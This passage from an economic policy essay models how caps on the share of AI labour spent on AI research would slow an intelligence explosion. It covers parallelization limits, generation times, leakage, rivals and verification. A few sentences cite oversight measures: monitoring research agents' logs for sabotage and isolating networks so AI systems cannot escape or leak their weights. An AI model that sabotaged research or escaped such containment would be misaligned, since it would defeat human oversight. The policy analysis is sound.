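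This is a mistake, because the spending share equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour only when the firm chooses its spending freely. A cap stops the firm from spending more on AI researchers, even though an extra dollar spent on them would buy more research than an extra dollar spent on experiments. The spending share then understates how strongly research depends on AI labour.

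Suppose a firm with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights spends half of its research budget on AI researchers and half on experiments, ignoring human staff. The elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour is 0.5, the same as AI labour's share of spending. A regulator then makes the firm cut its AI researchers' computing power to a tenth, but the firm runs as many experiments as before.

| | Before the cap | Under the cap |
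|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' share of research spending | 50% | 9% |
| Research effort | 1 | 0.24 |
| Elasticity of research effort to AI labour | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Response to capability, with γ = 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| The same response, calculated from the spending share | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Research effort falls by three quarters, so the cap slows progress a great deal. But each further improvement in AI now matters more, because AI labour has become the scarce input. The correct response rises above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 0.15, whereas the spending share would put it at a fifth of the threshold. A modeller who entered the capped share would conclude that the cap had broken the loop, when it had slowed the loop and made it more responsive. (All figures are arithmetic on the assumed values. They also assume that better AI can still increase the work done on the permitted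 chips.)

With complementary inputs, the elasticity of research input to AI labour always rises as labour becomes scarcer. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more labour raises research input by 0.06% when labour is at 1,000 times its starting level, by 0.14% at 100 times and by 0.28% at 10 times. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the elasticity stays at 0.5 whatever the cap. With a σ of 2.58, the cap in the table would lower the elasticity to 0.20, still about twice the spending share.

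To avoid the error, a modeller can use the spending share from a time without a cap to set w, then calculate the elasticity from the production function at the capped amount of labour. Even the earlier share could give the wrong w if the company could not buy as many chips as it wanted. Data from capped companies would be useless for Whitfill and Wu's method, which also depends on companies freely choosing how much labour and how many chips to use.

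The firm might also change how it uses AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future models should let companies choose which research tasks to automate as AI improves. A company with a small allowance of AI labour would presumably use it for the tasks where AI helps most and assign the rest to people. A cap would then slow AI progress less than a model with a fixed division of tasks predicts.

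### How many researchers can work at once

As Ho and Whitfill objected, the basic equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds the missing limit as another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that lets people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and put the results together. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an example. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them at the same time. In a simple version, with P for the largest number of researchers who can usefully work at once:

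useful research labour = the smaller of L and P

A cap that leaves more than P researchers has no effect at all. Suppose a company can run 20 million researcher-equivalents but can usefully employ only 200,000 at once. Lowering the research share from 10% to 1% reduces the AI workforce from 2 million to 200,000 and changes nothing, because the other 1.8 million were repeating work or waiting. Lowering it again to 0.1% leaves 20,000, and progress becomes 3.2 times slower if λ is 0.5. In the basic model, each of these cuts would have slowed progress by a factor of 3.2. (The numbers are assumptions for illustration.)

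Trammell gives two reasons to expect such a limit in AI research. First, some of the calculations in experiments and training runs have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten each one. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

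AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. P could therefore jump when AI takes over research from humans. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell thinks today's AI teams are much less diverse in their thinking than human teams, though developers could eventually make them more diverse.

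He distinguishes three later outcomes, depending on how fast P rises. If P grows at least as fast as the research workforce, the conventional result holds. If P grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the problems get harder, there is a slower explosion. If P grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

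The basic equation gives a rough idea of where these cases begin. Suppose P rises by m% whenever the software level rises by 1%. If P is the scarcer quantity, progress accelerates only if:

m > 1 / r

With r = 1.39, the dividing line is m = 0.72. Under a constant share, research labour rises by 1% for each 1% improvement in software, so an m between 0.72 and 1 corresponds to the slower explosion. This condition is a simplification derived here from the basic equation, and Trammell's model may behave differently near the line.

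When m is below 1, a constant cap also eventually loses its effect, because the permitted workforce grows faster than P. If m is 0.8 and the cap initially allows a tenth of the researchers the company could use, the permitted workforce catches up with P after about 17 doublings of software. From then on, a company with the cap progresses as fast as one without it at the same software level.

A company with more AI researchers than it can coordinate could assign the surplus to building coordination tools that raise P. But as Trammell points out, raising P is itself a research problem, with its own limit on how many researchers can work on it at once. A cap that removes only part of the surplus might therefore slow the company's research only slightly, even in the long run.

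Nobody has measured P for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show where a cap starts to matter, at least for that problem. The experiment would have to separate the limits on parallel work from the increasing difficulty of the problem. Modellers could also count these limits twice, because a low λ already allows for some duplicated work.

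### The time it takes to go round the loop

An improved training method doesn't produce better AI researchers until someone has trained a model with it. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. The basic equation assumes a generation time of zero, so every improvement immediately increases the research workforce.

When r is above 1, software in the basic equation reaches infinity at a definite date, a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this requires the generation time to approach zero. Each generation adds only a finite improvement, so reaching infinity by a given date takes infinitely many generations. If each generation takes at least a week, for instance, at most 52 fit into a year, and total growth that year is finite however large each improvement is.

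The generation time also has to fall quickly enough for there to be an asymptote. Ord uses an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AI systems think twice as fast, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote.

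To see how a fixed generation time changes the effect of a cap, suppose each generation takes three months. During that time the AI researchers work with the latest finished model, and their improvements go into use at the end. As in the earlier comparison of limits, r is 1.39, λ is 0.5, and the first doubling would take 4.5 months without a cap or any delay.

| | No cap | Share cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
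| Improvement in the first generation | 1.5 times | 1.15 times |
| Generations needed for nine doublings | 11 | 32 |
| Time for nine doublings | 33 months | 96 months |
| The same with no generation time | 28 months | 90 months |

(This is arithmetic on the basic equation, with research labour held constant during each generation.)

With a three-month generation time, the cap makes the first nine doublings take 2.9 times as long, compared with 3.2 times in the basic model. The generation time therefore makes little difference to the cap's effect over that period, but it makes a large difference afterwards. The uncapped equation without a generation time reaches infinity after about four years, whereas adding one limits the improvement in software by then to nearly 200,000-fold.

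Growth in this example is still faster than exponential. Every generation takes three months, but the first improves software 1.5-fold and the sixteenth improves it 4.4-fold, so the doubling time falls from about five months to six weeks. This is why Ord warns against treating a shrinking doubling time as a sign of an approaching asymptote.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model in which every improvement reaches the research workforce after a fixed delay. For any r above 1, the logarithm of the software level eventually grows r-fold during each delay. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that has improved 10-fold would then reach 100-fold after about 6.4 months, 10,000-fold after about 13 months and 100 million-fold after about 19 months.

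This long-run rate doesn't depend on how much computing power runs AI researchers, so it doesn't depend on the research share either. A constant cap would leave a developer behind without changing how fast the logarithm eventually grows. In the worked example, though, the capped developer gets close to this pattern only after improving its software more than a billionfold, which may be physically impossible. Over the range that matters first, the cap still makes progress almost three times slower.

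### Longer generations or smaller gains

A cap can slow the loop by making each generation take longer or by making the improvement in each generation smaller, depending on what determines the length of a generation.

Suppose a developer needs two months of research to double its software level, then three months to train the next model, and does no research during training. Each generation then takes five months. If a cap cuts AI labour to a tenth and λ is 0.5, research slows by a factor of 3.2.

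If the developer waits until its researchers have found a full doubling, research takes 6.3 months and the generation 9.3 months. If it keeps to its five-month schedule, its researchers find only about a third of a doubling in their two months, so the next model is only 25% better. At that rate, doubling the software takes almost 16 months. The developer would progress faster by training less often, because the three months of training would then bring a bigger improvement. A cap that looks equally strict on paper would slow it by a factor of 1.9 in one case and 3.2 in the other. (The example ignores the increasing difficulty of the problems.)

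In the first case, the effect of the cap shrinks as AI labour increases. Once the uncapped developer needs only three days for the research, it takes 3.1 months to produce a generation, and the capped developer takes 3.3. Nearly all of that time is training, which a cap on research labour does not slow down.

A cap lengthens each generation mostly in loops where AI labour takes up most of the time. According to Ord, an AI system can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. For scaffolding, the AI's own work may take up most of the loop, so less AI labour means a longer wait for the next version. For pretraining, the training run may determine how long the loop takes, and a cap mainly reduces the number of good ideas that go into the run.

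Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because a system that redesigns its own scaffolding still runs on the same model. Progress would then depend on slower loops, which have a minimum length. He finds it plausible that AI would first shorten the generations, accelerating growth, and that progress would become a fast exponential once they could get no shorter. A cap could delay the shortening of generations in the first phase. In the second, if training time sets the minimum length, a cap could only reduce the gain per generation.

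A minimum generation time doesn't make the process safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He proposes that frontier developers report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. A modeller who had those figures, and knew how each generation's time was split between research and training, could work out whether a cap would delay the next model or make it a smaller improvement.

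## Where the capped labour goes and whom the cap covers

In most of the calculations so far, the AI labour that a cap removes from research goes unused. A real developer would use the chips for something else, such as running experiments, serving customers or working on safety. Each of these uses could restore some of the progress lost to the cap, and a developer not covered by the cap could restore more.

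### More experiments

Suppose a developer splits its research compute equally between AI researchers and experiments, and the two have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function. A regulator then limits AI researchers to 10% of that compute. If the developer gives the other 90% to experiments, research continues at 60% of its former pace. If the freed chips leave research altogether, the pace is 45%. (The first figure is √(0.1 × 0.9) / 0.5 and the second is √(0.1 × 0.5) / 0.5, with pace proportional to research input.)

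The benefit of extra experiments depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments.

| σ | Pace if the freed compute goes to experiments | Pace if it leaves research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 85% | 54% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.71 | 47% | 39% |

In the last row, extra experiments add little because too few AI researchers are left to design and interpret them.

A mild cap slows progress only slightly if the developer can move the freed chips to experiments. Limiting AI researchers to 40% of research compute instead of 50% slows progress by 2% if the freed chips run experiments, and by 11% if they are no longer used for research. If a developer had misjudged the split and given AI researchers 70%, a cap of 50% would speed up its progress by 9%.

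These examples limit AI researchers' share of research compute. A cap on the research share, s, works slightly differently because the denominator of s includes work for customers. Suppose a developer has 30 units of compute for AI researchers, 30 for experiments and 40 for customers, and s is capped at 10%. If the freed chips go to experiments, the developer can keep 4.4 units of AI researchers, and research runs at 52% of its uncapped pace. If the chips go to customers, total AI labour is larger, so the developer can keep 7 units, and the pace is 48%. The additional researchers make up for most of the experiments forgone by serving more customers.

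### More work for customers

Customers pay for AI labour, and the developer can spend the money on chips that later do research. Davidson and colleagues call this the economic feedback loop. Their model also has a technological loop, in which discoveries in one area make research in other areas more productive. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this means each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output. That dollar can pay for products, services or medical research as well as AI research, so a cap on AI research blocks only one way of meeting the condition.

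Cunningham and colleagues analyse the feedback loops among five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, experiment compute, and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. They use a matrix that gives, for each pair of stocks, how much faster one builds up when the other is 1% larger. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole system amplifies its own growth. When the five stocks grow in the proportions the system tends towards, an eigenvalue above 1 means that 1% more of that mix makes the additions to it more than 1% larger, so growth accelerates by itself.

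If chips and data build up in proportion to output, the condition becomes a sum of three channels that has to exceed 1:

- **Core loop:** this is the software feedback loop of the earlier models.
- **Training compute and data:** more capable AI earns money that pays for both, which makes AI more capable again. This channel needs no new algorithms.
- **Experiments and AI researchers:** more capable AI earns money that pays for more of each, and they find better algorithms.

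Since the channels add up, growth can accelerate even if the core loop is too weak on its own. Suppose the three channels contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.9. If each gain in capability then brought in half as much money again as before, the last two would rise to 0.3 and 0.15. The total would be 1.05, and growth would accelerate without any change in how well AI does research. (These values are assumptions for illustration.)

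A cap on the research share leaves all three channels open, because a developer that buys more chips may also run more AI researchers. Limiting the number of chips that run AI researchers would close part of the third channel, but the developer could still expand its experiments.

There is little direct evidence of how strong the economic channels are. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that the second channel alone would exceed 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised a developer's budget by about 15%. To meet that threshold, the budget would have to grow about twelvefold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown only about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception, and some of that growth probably came from extra chips and staff. The effect on the wider economy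 looks weaker still. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

The economic loops are also slower, because new chips need factories, data centres and electricity. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an estimate of 5 to 20 years for loops other than the algorithmic one, compared with a few months for the algorithmic loop. Investors may shorten the wait, because AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment. But they could also withdraw early if they expected a cap to leave a company with worse models.

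The slow loops may nevertheless be more likely to sustain accelerating progress. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of doing so by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and greater chip production about 80%. A cap on all research that improves AI, including chip design, would still not cover chip production.

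Releasing labour to customers may speed up the economic loops only briefly. The earlier firm had 10 units of compute for research agents and 40 for customers. A cap that cuts the agents to one unit leaves 49 for customers, 22% more, but the firm's software then improves at about a third of its former pace. If the software would otherwise have tripled in a year, the firm has less AI labour to sell after about three months than it would have had without the cap, and about 40% less after a year. This arithmetic assumes full automation, λ = 0.5 and no new chips. The cap would therefore raise revenue for a few months and then lower it, unless customers would have been slow to use the better systems.

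### Safety research

Policymakers may want the freed labour to go towards making AI safer. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support safety research with tax incentives, allocations of computing power, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once someone has developed it. Moving AI labour to safety research slows AI progress as much as removing it only if the safety results don't also make AI more capable.

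None of the models specifies which safety results would also help improve AI, and they are hard to identify. For example, according to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to weak-to-strong supervision, a safety problem in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. A good solution might help people supervise systems that are smarter than they are, but it might also let developers train capable models with cheaper, poorer data. Reading research agents' logs for signs of sabotage, or testing whether an isolated test environment can hold an agent, seems much less likely to improve the next model. A regulator who wanted to limit the spillover could fund monitoring and containment first, though this would leave out work on how to train models with better goals.

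### Research that the cap misses

Safety work with side benefits is one kind of leakage, meaning work that counts as something else but still improves AI. Engineering that cuts serving costs is another, and some customers may themselves be AI researchers who rent a developer's models. If a fraction ℓ of all work outside the cap improves AI, then:

true research share = cap + ℓ × (1 − cap)

Suppose a regulator cuts the share of a developer's AI labour spent on improving AI from 50% to 10%, but 20% of the other 90% still improves AI. The true share is then 10% + 0.2 × 90%, or 28%. With λ = 0.5, progress falls to 75% of its former pace instead of 45%. The table gives the pace for other amounts of leakage and for a stricter cap.

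| Leakage from the remaining work | Pace under a 10% cap | Pace under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 14% |
| 5% | 54% | 34% |
| 20% | 75% | 64% |
| 40% | 96% | 90% |

With 20% leakage, a regulator who tightens the cap from 10% to 1% gains much less than one would expect from a tenfold cut, and would do better to reduce the leakage.

The table assumes that leakage began only with the cap, as it would if the developer relabelled its research in response. If 20% of other work had always improved AI, the true share would have been 60% at the start, and the 10% cap would lower the pace to 68%. Leaked work may be less useful than dedicated research, in which case ℓ should be smaller.

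Leakage matters most when the share is small. If a developer puts 1% of its AI labour into research and has to cut that to 0.1%, but 1% of its other work then starts to improve AI, the true share is 1.1%, slightly more than before the cap. Leakage also sets a minimum for a share that is supposed to fall as software improves. At r = 1.39, a share that starts at 50% has to fall to about 9% after nine doublings to keep progress steady, which is impossible if 20% of all other work improves AI.

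### A rival outside the cap

Suppose the leading developer has to cut its research share from 50% to 10%, while a rival with 30% of the leader's computing power keeps its share at 50%. For every 100 units of inference compute the leader owns, the leader now uses 10 to run AI researchers and the rival uses 15. The table compares both developers' paces, at the same software level, with the leader's pace before the cap.

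| | Only AI labour matters | Labour and experiments matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Capped leader | 45% | 45% |
| Capped leader that moves the freed compute to experiments | 45% | 60% |
| Uncapped rival | 55% | 30% |

(The middle column uses λ = 0.5. The right column uses the earlier Cobb-Douglas example and gives the rival 30% of the leader's original experiment compute.)

If only labour matters, a rival needs just over 20% of the leader's computing power to progress faster than the capped leader. If experiments matter as much as labour, it needs about 45%, or 60% if the leader puts the freed chips into experiments. Having a lot of computing power for experiments would thus protect a capped leader from smaller rivals.

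Even a faster rival might need years to overtake the leader. Suppose only labour matters, r is 1.39, and the leader's next doubling would have taken 4.5 months without the cap. A rival that starts one doubling behind catches up after about four years. It would need less time if it could copy the leader's discoveries. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that ideas or methods spread quickly. Once the rival leads, the cap has slowed the most advanced developer to 55% of the old pace rather than 45%, and the regulator doesn't control that developer.

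Governments face the same problem. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States considers slowing down alone, and analysts warn that China would continue and gain a dangerous advantage. Under Plan A's joint agreement, at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in sites that inspectors can audit.

A secret project could use all of the remaining 1.5% for research, so a stricter cap needs more complete coverage. Under a 1% cap, hidden chips running only AI researchers could do about 1.5 times as much AI research as all of China's declared chips. Under a 10% cap, they could do about 15% as much. This arithmetic assumes equally good software and chips that all run trained models, but a secret project would also need chips for experiments.

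### Proposals for pacing automated research

Chan and colleagues would have policymakers develop ways to slow or pause the expansion of automated AI research, but their options don't include a fixed research share. Besides the limits on capability growth discussed earlier, they suggest several measures:

- Governments could let companies continue only if they have adequate safeguards, such as reliable monitoring of their automated research, or have consulted more widely.
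- Data centres that run automated AI research could face closer oversight, with emergency procedures that include ways to pause particular research workloads.
- Companies could have to run some tests and deployments on isolated networks, so that AI systems can't escape or leak their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

To pause only the research workloads, a regulator would have to identify them. A regulator that could do this reliably would also have most of what it needs to enforce a cap on the research share.

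Chan and colleagues want stronger reporting and auditing rules to apply mainly to companies whose systems are at the frontier in their ability to do AI research, or pass some threshold for it. This seems a better test for a cap than company size, which could miss the smaller rival in the example. A capability threshold would cover that rival by the time it caught up.

They also want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would be too fast for normal policymaking. A report by the think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) describes a similar request, a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid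 capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

A cap on the share of AI labour spent on AI research is harder to verify than a limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and the size of training runs. The coalition would set the training limits in FLOP and track chips and their use. Inspectors can check such a limit by counting operations, but to check a cap on the research share they would also need to know what the operations were for. An agent debugging a bank's software and one debugging a training program may run very similar operations on the same chips.

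*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying rules for AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides trust to run calculations without revealing private data. The trusted data centre could perhaps classify samples of a company's workloads and report only the share that was AI research. This would still require a classifier that companies could not easily fool.

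Chan and colleagues also warn that slower progress would delay medical cures and other technologies, which an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. They add that a government could abuse its power to slow research, using a badly designed mechanism to hold back every company except one it favours. In the basic equation with λ = 0.5, if two equally large companies start level and only one has to cut its research share from 50% to 10%, the exempt company's software improves 2.2 times as fast as the other's.
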